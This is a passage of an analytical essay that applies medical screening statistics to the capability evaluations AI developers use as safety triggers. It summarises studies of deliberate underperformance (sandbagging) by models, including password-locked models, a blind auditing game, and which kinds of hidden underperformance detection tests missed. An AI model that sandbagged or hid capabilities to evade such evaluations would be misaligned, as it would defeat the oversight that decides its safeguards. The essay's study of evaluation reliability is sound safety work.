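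The agency can thus calculate a whole ROC curve without a confirmed diversion, because removing 8 kg of plutonium changes the expected difference by 8 kg. An AI developer could adopt the same kind of policy, naming the level of harm it must detect and the miss and false-alarm rates it will accept. But it could not calculate whether its evaluation meets the target for misses, because nobody knows how many points a model gains on an evaluation when it crosses a capability threshold.

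### Two tests and no reference standard

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that researchers can sometimes estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing who has the condition. Their method is now common in animal medicine. According to *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, the world animal health organisation recommends validating tests with this kind of model, called a *latent class* model because each animal's true status is hidden, or latent.

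In the basic design, every animal in two populations takes both tests, and the condition is more common in one population than in the other. Let s₁ and s₂ be the sensitivities of the tests and f₁ and f₂ their false-positive rates. The probability that both tests are positive is then

p × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − p) × f₁ × f₂,

as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out. The other three combinations of results have similar formulas. The table shows invented results for 2,000 animals in each population.

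| | Both positive | Only test 1 positive | Only test 2 positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 565 | 335 | 185 | 915 |
| Population B | 121 | 219 | 109 | 1,551 |

Each row has a known total, so it contains three independent counts, making six in all. There are also six unknowns: two sensitivities, two false-positive rates and two prevalences. One solution has a prevalence of 50% in population A and 10% in population B. Test 1 then has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and test 2 has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Swapping the labels "infected" and "healthy" gives another solution, which researchers reject by assuming that both tests are better than chance.

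According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, R tests require at least R/(2^(R−1) − 1) populations. Two tests therefore require two populations, and three tests require one. With a single test the denominator is zero, so no number of populations is enough.

Besides enough equations, the method needs three conditions to hold. The populations must have different prevalences, or the second only repeats the information in the first. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. The tests must also be *conditionally independent*. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that this means one test's result does not help predict the other's if the animal's true status is known. The method relies on this because it attributes all agreement between the tests, beyond what chance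 would produce, to the animals' true status.

Suppose the assumption fails completely, so that two AI evaluations always agree, and each flags 60% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Both flag the same 40% of models in a group where half are dangerous, and the same 24% in a group where 10% are dangerous. Because the evaluations make the same mistakes, the calculation gives each a sensitivity of 100% and a false-positive rate of zero, instead of 60% and 20%. It also estimates the share of dangerous models in the two groups as 40% and 24%, instead of 50% and 10%.

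Milder dependence is common in medicine. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that tests often measure the same substance, or all work better on severe cases, and that ignoring this dependence biases the estimates. Researchers can add terms for shared errors if they have enough tests. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did so for two blood tests that measured the same biological process in sheep and goats. It used four tests on one population, which give 15 independent counts for nine basic unknowns. Two tests on two populations give only six counts for six basic unknowns, which leaves none for estimating shared errors.

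AI evaluations are likely to share errors. Two written biology tests both reward skill at written tests, which a harmless model may also have, so both may wrongly flag it. If the same team uses the same prompts and tools to elicit a model's abilities in both tests, a weakness in its approach can hide the capability in both. Errors can also be shared because a model just above the capability threshold may fail every test, while one far above it passes them all. A written test and a supervised laboratory trial would share fewer errors than two written tests, but both could still depend on the same elicitation.

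The other assumptions are also doubtful. A developer could use older and newer models as its two populations, but the tests may not have the same error rates for both. The groups would also be tiny compared with the thousands of animals in the example. Even a good fit would only sort the models into two classes, which might differ in how well they do on tests instead of in whether they are dangerous.

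Latent class methods also need positives to estimate sensitivity, although nobody has to label them. If neither group contains a dangerous model, every alarm is false and sensitivity can't be estimated from the results.

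## Can constructed positives stand in for real ones?

A developer with no dangerous models to test can make constructed positives by training or instructing ordinary models. It then gives them to testers who do not know which models are positives and counts how many the evaluation flags, much as airports test screeners with artificial threats in X-ray images. AI researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people.

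A developer can make as many constructed positives as its budget allows, which removes the shortage of cases. But the rate measured on them may not apply to positives that nobody deliberately created. Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers made to perform worse or look safer than they otherwise would.

### Models told to look safer

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to detect models that change their behaviour during an evaluation. Two of the four researchers are independent and two work at the UK AI Security Institute. They used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, and a statistical method from educational testing. Item response theory gives each question a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and gives each model a level θ, here its general tendency to respond safely. Then

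probability of a safe response = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a sharpness of 1.5, a model at level 2 has a 95% chance of responding safely to a question of difficulty 0 and an 18% chance at difficulty 3. If it fails many easy questions and passes many hard ones, its pattern of answers is improbable even if its total score is ordinary. A *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable the pattern is.

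The researchers calculated this statistic for 171 ordinary models, presumed to be negatives, and put the cut-off at the 10th percentile. This fixes only the false-positive rate, at 10%. They call the cut-off a "policy choice" about how many genuine models an auditor would needlessly re-examine.

The positives were models given an instruction saying that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. Underperforming therefore meant refusing more than usual, which made a model look safer than it was. Some runs applied the instruction to every request. Others applied it only to the type of harm where the model was weakest, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The instruction came in three wordings.

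| Wording | Runs flagged: weakest type of harm only | Runs flagged: after a trigger phrase only | Runs flagged: every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All three | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The test flagged 80–100% of selective runs but only 18–70% of uniform ones. A model that is more cautious everywhere has a consistent pattern of answers, so it looks like an ordinary model at a safer level. With the plain and persona wordings, the test flagged 19% of uniform runs, not far above the 10% of ordinary models it flags by design.

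One cut-off on one test can thus have very different sensitivities for different kinds of positive. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is underperforming. A pass lowers that probability to about 1% if the concern is selective underperformance in the weakest area, but only to 9% if it is uniform underperformance of the plain or persona kind. The groups are also small, so even 10 flags in 10 runs are consistent with a true rate as low as 74%, by the same kind of 95% bound as for the 20 older models.

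Comparing a model with its own past, which isn't possible for a new model, helped detect the uniform runs. A 40-question test flagged 84% of them because the model's level had moved too far from an earlier estimate. The two tests together detected 94–97% of runs of each kind, although their combined false-positive rate must be at least 10%.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models trained to underperform might be harder to catch than models merely told to. More importantly for triggers, the study measured how well deliberate underperformance on a safety benchmark could be detected, not whether any model had a dangerous capability. A developer therefore cannot use its detection rates as the sensitivity of a capability evaluation.

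### Skills hidden behind a password

Earlier work came closer to capability evaluation by hiding skills in a model and trying to recover them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password supplied the reference standard, because the researchers could use it to measure what each model could really do.

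The hidden skills were harmless: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them a little further) without using the password. For tasks that required a long answer, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked other subjects, even those locked with different passwords.

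Recovery was incomplete in several cases. Explanations of code mistakes stayed well below their hidden level no matter how many reference answers the researchers used. Demonstrations from a mediocre model raised performance above that model's level but often left it far below the hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Rewarding correct answers without any demonstrations recovered most of the coding skill, but it worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model started out so weak that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. They conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations, which is the kind of skill a developer would most want to know about.

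A password lock may also be easier to undo than a natural failure to show a skill, because the researchers trained each model directly to give strong answers with the password. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

### A blind trial of the testers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used human testers. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. A model counted as underperforming only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with the password than without it. The testers did not know how many of the five models underperformed.

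After up to 160 hours of work, the testers had correctly flagged one of the two underperforming models but wrongly flagged all three benign ones, so they had classified one of the five correctly. With permission to train the models and up to 80 more hours, they got two of the five right. Detecting one underperforming model out of two is consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from 3% to 97% at 90% confidence, and the researchers say they had too few models to estimate detection rates.

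The false alarms are informative because blind trials with only positives cannot produce any. But they probably overstate the rate for ordinary models, because the team tried to provoke false alarms by giving two of the benign models odd habits, such as switching languages.

The researchers found that training on one correct demonstration of a task restored full performance in both underperforming models. The same training sometimes raised the scores of benign models too, so a higher score was poor evidence that a model had been underperforming. This is less of a problem for a capability trigger, because a developer deciding on safeguards needs the model's best score, regardless of why it scored lower before.

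An evaluation can miss a dangerous model in two ways, and these experiments with hidden skills test only for the first. The evaluation may fail to bring out what the model can do. It may also bring out the skill but score it below the trigger, because nobody knows which score corresponds to a capability for severe harm. To test for this second failure, a developer would need to construct a model with the dangerous capability and have an independent way to confirm it, but making that model would create the hazard that the safeguards are meant to contain.

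### Obvious and borderline cases

Medicine has long had tests that do well on clear cases but disappoint in use. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein explained that a test can seem better than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They thought broader studies might have prevented the early optimism about two tests, including one for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein linked to some cancers.

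Variation in a test's performance between groups of patients is now called the *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most errors occur in people close to the line between having a condition and not having it. A pregnancy test would appear more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most pregnancies are well established, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks. In another of their hypothetical examples, a test for bacterial infection has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% when researchers compare hospital patients known to be infected with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, but 72% and 92% in the general population. At a prevalence of 10%, the probability that a positive result is correct falls from 78% to 50%.

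Constructed positives are especially prone to overstating a test's accuracy because the researcher chooses how severe to make them. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers took known doses of drugs and police officers trained in drug recognition tried to identify the drugs. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers did worse at the lower dose. The experiment's headline accuracy figures came from doses three and six times the usual prescription.

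The size of the effect varies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found little change after leaving out studies that had recruited their healthy patients separately, but only five studies remained, and their combined sensitivity was 80%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%.

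Borderline cases matter a great deal for AI triggers because, if capabilities grow gradually, the first model to cross a threshold will be only just above it. In the earlier example with a trigger of 55 points, a developer whose constructed models averaged 75 would measure a sensitivity of 98%. If the first truly dangerous models averaged 50, the actual sensitivity would be 31%. Missing a model just above the threshold might do less harm than missing one far beyond it, and the next evaluation gives another chance to catch it, as repeated bowel screening does. But the developer would still have released at least one dangerous model while believing that its evaluation missed only one in fifty.

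### How the making changes the result

How researchers make a stand-in also affects whether a test finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to make 61 small language models with harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then looked for the quirks with four techniques that examine a model's internal activity. Success depended strongly on the training method. The techniques often did worse when the researchers had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a habit, than when they had trained the model on the quirk separately.

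This suggests that artificial models make a test look better than it is, but *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found a bias in the other direction. Narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. Among 19 models from the same project, one of the techniques worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In another collection, training had left a model so limited that it answered yes or no to a question about buying a car and gave no reason when asked for one. This made its hidden decision rule harder to discover than in an undamaged model.

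Both studies looked for quirks, not capabilities, and most of their models were very small. Still, a developer can't assume that the sensitivity it measures on constructed models is too high, or that it is too low. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a constructed model shows the intended behaviour, keeps the original's general abilities and produces natural-looking output. One of their methods for repairing damage is to average the numerical weights of the original and the altered model:

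new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights.

The value of q runs from 0, where the model is unchanged, to 1, where it is fully altered. A developer could use the same method to make a graded series of constructed positives, much as a drug company adds decreasing amounts of antibody to blood samples. The series would show how weak a capability can become before the evaluation stops detecting it. A skill may not grow in proportion to q, so the developer would have to measure the skill separately at each step.

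### Human experts and earlier models

People who already have a dangerous skill are another possible stand-in. Their professional record confirms the skill independently of the test, and AI models have no such reference standard. If many experts score below the trigger, it would miss many people known to have the skill. For example, Anthropic's bound for its virology questions with images was the expert average of 22.1%. If the experts' scores were symmetrical around that average, half of them would have tested negative.

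A good result with experts is less reassuring, because models and people reach their scores differently. A virologist may have excellent laboratory technique but remember the literature imperfectly, whereas a model may recall the literature well and still be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed.

Experts would be more useful in an uplift trial. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, for example, another group could have had a human expert to consult. If even that group had scored below the bound for significant risk, the bound would have been too high or the trial too insensitive. The result would also have helped answer Epoch AI's objection that no group could reach an uplift of 5.

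A developer can also compare a new model with an earlier one that it has already placed under safeguards. For example, it might flag every model that scores at least as high as Claude Opus 4 did. The developer then doesn't need a theory of what a dangerous model should score, and it can reuse the judgement it has already made about error costs. But nobody has confirmed that Opus 4 was dangerous. The rule can make later decisions consistent with the decision on Opus 4 without showing that any of them is right. If the safeguards on Opus 4 were a false alarm, the rule will repeat that error for every later model that scores as high.

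The comparison also depends on the test. Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same on Anthropic's weapons knowledge questions, so this rule would have flagged Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared. Taylor and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave their testers a small model known to be benign for comparison. The small model scored 97% at noughts and crosses, better than some much larger models, so a larger benign model could look as if it were underperforming.

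### Does a miss tell more than a hit?

When a developer is unsure whether its evaluation is adequate, how much it learns from one constructed model depends on whether that model is easier or harder to detect than a real dangerous one. The table uses invented detection rates.

| Constructed model | Adequate evaluation detects it | Inadequate evaluation detects it | A hit multiplies the odds that the evaluation is adequate by | A miss multiplies them by |
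|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to detect than a real one | 97% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| Harder to detect than a real one | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |

With easy models, a miss is much stronger evidence than a hit, and it takes about ten hits to offset one miss. With hard models, a hit is stronger evidence than a miss. The high drug doses and the password locks suggest that constructed positives are often easy, so a developer should usually give more weight to a miss. The models in the blind trial are an exception because their makers were trying to defeat the testers.

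A miss counts only if the developer has confirmed that the model has the skill, for example by unlocking it with a password. Such a miss disproves the claim that a low score rules the skill out, but it does not show how often the evaluation would miss the skill in real models. A hit supports only the narrower claim that the evaluation can detect this skill at this strength in a model made this way. Even 59 hits in 59 attempts would show a miss rate below 5% only for models of the same kind, and variants of one original model would count as far fewer than 59 independent cases.

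## Where does the screening model fail for AI?

A developer with enough real positives to draw an ROC curve would still differ from a screening clinic in several ways. Each new AI model tends to be more capable than the last, and people decide what level of ability counts as dangerous. A developer makes only a few decisions, each with high stakes. It also runs the test itself and bears the burden of false alarms, while much of the harm from misses falls on outsiders.

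### A population that keeps changing

A bowel screening programme tests much the same kind of people every year, but a developer's models grow more capable, so the prior probability that the next one has crossed a threshold rises. In the earlier worked example with an error-cost ratio of 10, the best cut-off is 2.15 at a prior of 1%, 0.95 at 10% and −0.15 at 50%. The developer should therefore lower its trigger with each generation, even if the evaluation works as well as before and the harm from each error stays the same.

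The slope formula can handle this if the developer estimates a new prior for each model, but it only concerns whether a particular model has the capability. If capabilities keep growing, some model will eventually cross the threshold and the trigger will probably fire, so the developer also needs to know how late it will fire. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety arguments often assume evaluators will see warning signs before a dangerous capability develops.

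### How late the alarm comes

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this delay mathematically. They measure danger on a single scale and assume that tests can be ordered by the severity of the danger they detect. A *test-sensitivity function*, r(y), gives the rate at which the tests detect danger around level y. It is higher where evaluators have more good tests. The evaluators' estimate of an AI system's danger is the highest level that any test has detected. Bova and colleagues assume no false positives, so the estimate is never too high.

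Suppose the threshold is at level y\* and the system has reached a higher level, yₜ. The evaluators miss the crossing if none of the tests between those levels detects anything. The chance of detecting it is

1 − exp(−R),

where R is the area under r(y) between y\* and yₜ. If the rate is a constant k over that range, the chance is

1 − exp(−k × (yₜ − y\*)).

In their illustrations, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. Constant rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. In another case, the lower rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators could not afford to build harder tests. The table gives the chance of detection in each case.

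| Levels past the threshold | Rate of 2 | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 59% |

If danger rises by one level per time step, the average lag before detection is 0.5 steps at a rate of 2 and 1.5 steps at a rate of 0.5. These averages exclude undetected crossings. At the lower rate, evaluators miss just under 10% of crossings if testing stays constant and 40% if it thins out. If the threshold were beyond the point where testing thins out, they would miss more than 80%.

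The estimate of danger is also too low on average. The error approaches 1/k, which is half a level when the rate k is 2 and two levels when it is 0.5.

Sensitivity here is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves past it. A cancer test also finds advanced cases more easily than early ones, but the mix of the two in a screening programme is fairly stable. For an AI developer, the mix of systems just past the threshold and systems far past it depends on how fast its models improve and how often it tests them.

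The same formula gives how far below the threshold an alarm has to be set. If the developer sets it b levels below, the chance that it has gone off by the time a system reaches the threshold is 1 − exp(−k × b). For a 90% chance, b has to be 2.3/k, which is about 1.2 levels at a rate of 2 and 4.6 at a rate of 0.5. Google DeepMind could size its safety buffer this way if it knew k, but Bova and colleagues say such rates are hard to infer from real evaluations.

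The assumption of no false positives also removes the trade-off that an ROC curve describes, because an extra test can then only help. But an alarm that comes too early means months of unnecessary safeguards, so the calculation is better for comparing ways of testing than for setting a trigger. For example, Bova and colleagues find that if evaluators spend their whole budget on tests near the current level of danger, their underestimate grows over time. Testing only at the threshold leaves them unable to see how fast danger is rising towards it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between the two.

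Researchers can measure detection lag and false alarms together, at least in simulations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested a detection method on artificial data in which AI capabilities suddenly began to grow twice as fast. The method detected the change about three months later. When the noise in the data rose from half the baseline level to four times that level, detection took 4.1 times as long on average. The researchers also checked for false positives by running the method on data without any acceleration. The method detects a change in the pace of progress rather than a dangerous capability, but a developer could describe an evaluation in the same way, by its average delay at a given rate of false alarms.

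A negative result also goes out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as an AI system changes. They recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold, and the same rule could apply to a negative result.

### A condition that people define

When developers set a capability threshold, they come closer to deciding what counts as dangerous than pathologists do, even when pathologists disagree about a borderline tumour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a threshold as the level at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. It predicts that thresholds will change as those tools and society's defences change, so the same model could be above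 the threshold one year and below it the next.

Whether a model counts as a positive also depends on what it is compared with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many organisations now assess *marginal risk*, the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and that they use the idea inconsistently. A model that helps with cyberattacks might count as a positive compared with a world without AI, but as a negative compared with what rivals already offer.

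Some threshold definitions are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 25% for defining its thresholds in numbers. Only one threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, had a quantitative definition, and the company did not explain how it would measure the speed-up.

Medicine has this problem too, since the results of bowel screening depend heavily on whether advanced polyps count as cases. Screening still works because a programme can choose one definition and measure its test against that definition. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that developers agree on a capability threshold when they design an evaluation, and define it clearly enough for experts to agree on whether a result exceeds it. That would stop a developer from redefining the threshold after a worrying score, though the developer could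 still revise it between evaluations. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, for instance, committed the company to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

More seriously, the slope formula gives every miss the same cost. A model barely past a threshold may be hardly more dangerous than one just below it. At a constant detection rate of 0.5, the formula of Bova and colleagues implies that evaluators miss 61% of systems one level past the threshold but only 8% of those five levels past it. If harm grows with distance past the threshold, evaluators mostly miss the less harmful models, so the average harm from a dangerous model overstates the cost of a miss.

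A developer could deal with this by estimating harm at each level of capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends basing misuse thresholds on expected harm. Expected harm fits graded capabilities better than a yes-or-no condition does, but it requires more information. The paper finds that data on biological risks are scarce, and it still lacks expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

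### Does a positive result only lead to a harder test?

Righetti (2024) argued in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a model that fails a biology test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may know obscure facts about viruses and still be unable to work out why an experiment failed. Even if it can help an expert do this, a beginner may not know what to ask or how to follow the advice. Sceptics can therefore raise a reasonable objection each time a model passes, and the company then builds a harder test. Righetti feared that models might match experts on every available test by 2025 or 2026, while decision-makers still thought the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

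Passing a capability test is a positive result in screening terms, and a company can reasonably follow it with more tests if it fixes the number beforehand. Suppose a company uses four independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 50%, and acts only if all four are positive. The combined sensitivity is 81% and the combined false-positive rate is 6%. If the company instead responds to every pass by writing another test, it never acts, so the procedure's sensitivity is zero.

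The evidence since 2024 supports Righetti's claim that a pass is hard to interpret. When he wrote, AI models were well below PhD researchers at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, as tested by LAB-Bench, a benchmark released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on such problems, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

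When Anthropic (2026) explained its new policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case from those tests that the risk was low, but it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

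Companies have nevertheless acted on ambiguous results, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity although the company had no "definitive evidence", according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. After GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score, OpenAI built a harder test, which is consistent with Righetti's argument. But it then accepted the result and declared the model Critical. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical, according to its August announcement. Sceptics also have fewer grounds to object in cybersecurity, because an attack either works or fails.

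These decisions only partly answer Righetti, whose concern was very costly measures such as pausing development. Anthropic says its stronger safeguards came at a reasonable cost, and OpenAI went on to release Astra. Anthropic also says its uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action. So far, then, positive results have been enough for safeguards that a company can afford. Requiring a higher probability of danger before taking a more expensive measure is reasonable, but the available biology tests may be unable to show that the probability is that high.

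Righetti proposed agreeing in advance on a test convincing enough to justify costly action. In his example, non-experts would each get $50,000 and a simple laboratory and try to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor, and the rest only the internet. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a similar proposal for *limit evals*, the hardest relevant tests that developers could in principle run. Developers would then design cheaper tests so that any model failing them would very probably fail the limit eval too.

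A limit eval could serve as a reference standard for a safe task of similar difficulty, giving developers labelled positives with which to measure the sensitivity of their cheaper tests on that task. They would still need to decide what counts as a positive result. Righetti asks whether it would be enough for 5% of participants to succeed, or whether it should be 50%. Anthropic's experience suggests that such a trial could also finish too late to help with the model it tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises developers to set "good, not perfect" thresholds and err on the side of safety when data are limited. Following that advice would mean acting on the cheaper tests until the trial finishes.

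### Few decisions, with related errors

Scotland's bowel screening programme tests hundreds of thousands of people a year, so the average harm from errors per person is a good guide to its actual results. An AI developer may make release decisions about only a few frontier models a year, and one miss could cause more harm than all its other errors together. An average over thousands of imaginary releases can seem irrelevant to those decisions.

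But minimising expected cost does not require repeated decisions. The action probability derived earlier applies even to a single patient the doctor will never see again. Decision theorists usually justify minimising expected cost by requiring consistent preferences between gambles, which applies to one-off choices too.

Repetition matters more for checking the inputs. Suppose a developer believes that each of its next ten models has a 1% probability of being dangerous. If it is right and the cases are independent, there is a 90% chance that none will be dangerous. If the true probability is 10%, that chance is still 35%. The developer would therefore learn little from ten harmless models about whether its prior was right, even if it could recognise a dangerous one.

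The slope formula also assumes that the decision-maker is risk-neutral, so that a loss 100 times as large counts as 100 times as bad. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) note in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* that nearly all uses of signal detection theory make this assumption.

In a single decision, risk aversion works like a higher error-cost ratio, so the slope formula still applies. A risk-averse decision-maker gives extra weight to large losses. If the badness of a loss is its size raised to the power of 1.5, a miss that does 100 times as much damage as a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad. The action probability then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and in the worked example with a prevalence of 1%, the best false-positive rate rises from 16% to 56%.

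Across several decisions, whether errors occur together also matters. Suppose an evaluation has a 5% chance of missing each of ten dangerous models. The expected number of misses is 0.5 whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one miss and almost no chance of ten. If they all depend on one blind spot in the evaluation, there is a 95% chance of no misses and a 5% chance of ten. A risk-neutral developer would consider the two cases equally bad. If the number of misses is instead raised to the power of 1.5, the second case is about 2.7 times as bad.

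A risk-averse developer should therefore prefer evaluations with different weaknesses and should not judge each release separately. False alarms can also occur together, since a badly designed test might delay every harmless model a company makes. A risk-averse developer would want to avoid that too, but it affects the trigger less if the worst possible miss is much more harmful than a long series of delays.

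### The developer runs the test

Unlike a person taking a bowel screening test, an AI developer may have a reason to want a false negative, because a positive result can delay a release. The developer can also affect the score through how hard it tries to elicit the capability.

Poor elicitation can have the same effect as a higher trigger. In the earlier example, where dangerous models averaged 50 points and harmless ones 30, a trigger of 55 had a sensitivity of 31%. If less thorough testing lowers every score by 10 points, the sensitivity falls to 7% and the false-positive rate falls from 0.6% to 0.02%. The developer has then moved along the same ROC curve without changing its published trigger. If only the dangerous models' scores fall by 10 points, perhaps because hard tasks need more elicitation, the curve becomes worse and the area under it falls from 0.92 to 0.76.

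A company can cause this without deliberately hiding anything. Bova and colleagues point out that being first to release brings large advantages, and a rival's expected release date can act as a deadline for safety tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o1 with far fewer resources than its own example protocol called for. METR expected its results to underestimate the model's abilities, partly because it had little time to improve the software that let the model act as an agent. Bova and colleagues also describe *motivated reasoning*, in which staff with a deadline dismiss a warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

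On the other hand, developers have a commercial reason to bring out the skills customers want, such as programming. That may help cybersecurity evaluations more than biological weapons evaluations, because few customers want skills relevant to biological weapons.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors access to confidential information and letting them choose their own measures. They say developers can currently strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use such information. Independence would reduce the incentive to get a low score, but not remove it if the developer chose and paid the auditor. They therefore recommend rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, and research into other ways to pay for audits.

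### Whose costs should count?

The error-cost ratio depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose a false alarm costs the developer 1 unit and its users 0.5, while a miss costs the developer 20 units in lawsuits and lost business and costs outsiders 980. If the developer counts only its own costs, the ratio is 20 and the action probability is about 5%. If it counts everyone's, the ratio is 667 and the action probability is 0.15%. At a 1% probability that a model is dangerous, the developer would add extra safeguards before release if it counted everyone's costs, but not if it counted only its own.

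False alarms harm outsiders too. For example, Axios reported that Astra's safeguards risk interrupting legitimate work. Including this harm lowers the ratio, but in this example the effect is small compared with the harm a miss does to outsiders.

Kaivanto and Steel approach the question through *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Philosophers who stress this risk argue that how sure someone must be before accepting a claim depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. In Richard Rudner's well-known example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Kaivanto and Steel use the slope formula to calculate how much more evidence is needed.

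They find that this literature has largely neglected base rates, or prevalence. In one of their examples, a missed case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and the test has a d′ of 1. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a figure they use for the United States, the best cut-off has a false-positive rate of 1.6% and a sensitivity of 14%. At 0.87%, the prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province, the best cut-off has a false-positive rate of 78% and a sensitivity of 96%.

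A tenfold change in the prior odds has the same effect on the required slope as a tenfold change in the cost ratio. Kaivanto and Steel conclude that base rates influence the best cut-off much more than error costs do, which is true when base rates vary more than cost ratios. AI developers are unsure of both the prior and the cost ratio. A developer who thinks the prior is 1% and the cost ratio is 1,000 would choose the same trigger as one who thinks the prior is 10% and the cost ratio is 91. Outsiders therefore cannot infer a developer's values from its trigger unless they also know its prior.

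A fixed trigger can also imply a value judgement that nobody intended. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in US prisons as in the general population, and Kaivanto and Steel argue that using the same cut-off for prisoners as for everyone else can amount to placing a lower value on prisoners' lives. Similarly, if the prior for new AI models rises from 1% to 10% and the developer keeps its trigger at the same slope of the ROC curve, the implied error-cost ratio falls to one-eleventh of its earlier value, as if a miss had become much less serious relative to a false alarm.

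In medicine, a cut-off might reflect the costs to the patient, the doctor, the hospital, the insurer or the national health system. Kaivanto and Steel leave the question of whose costs should count to moral philosophy. The slope formula gives the lowest total cost only if the costs assigned to both kinds of error cover everyone affected. This is a strong reason not to let an AI developer count only its own costs, but it leaves open who should estimate the harm to outsiders or choose the cost ratio.

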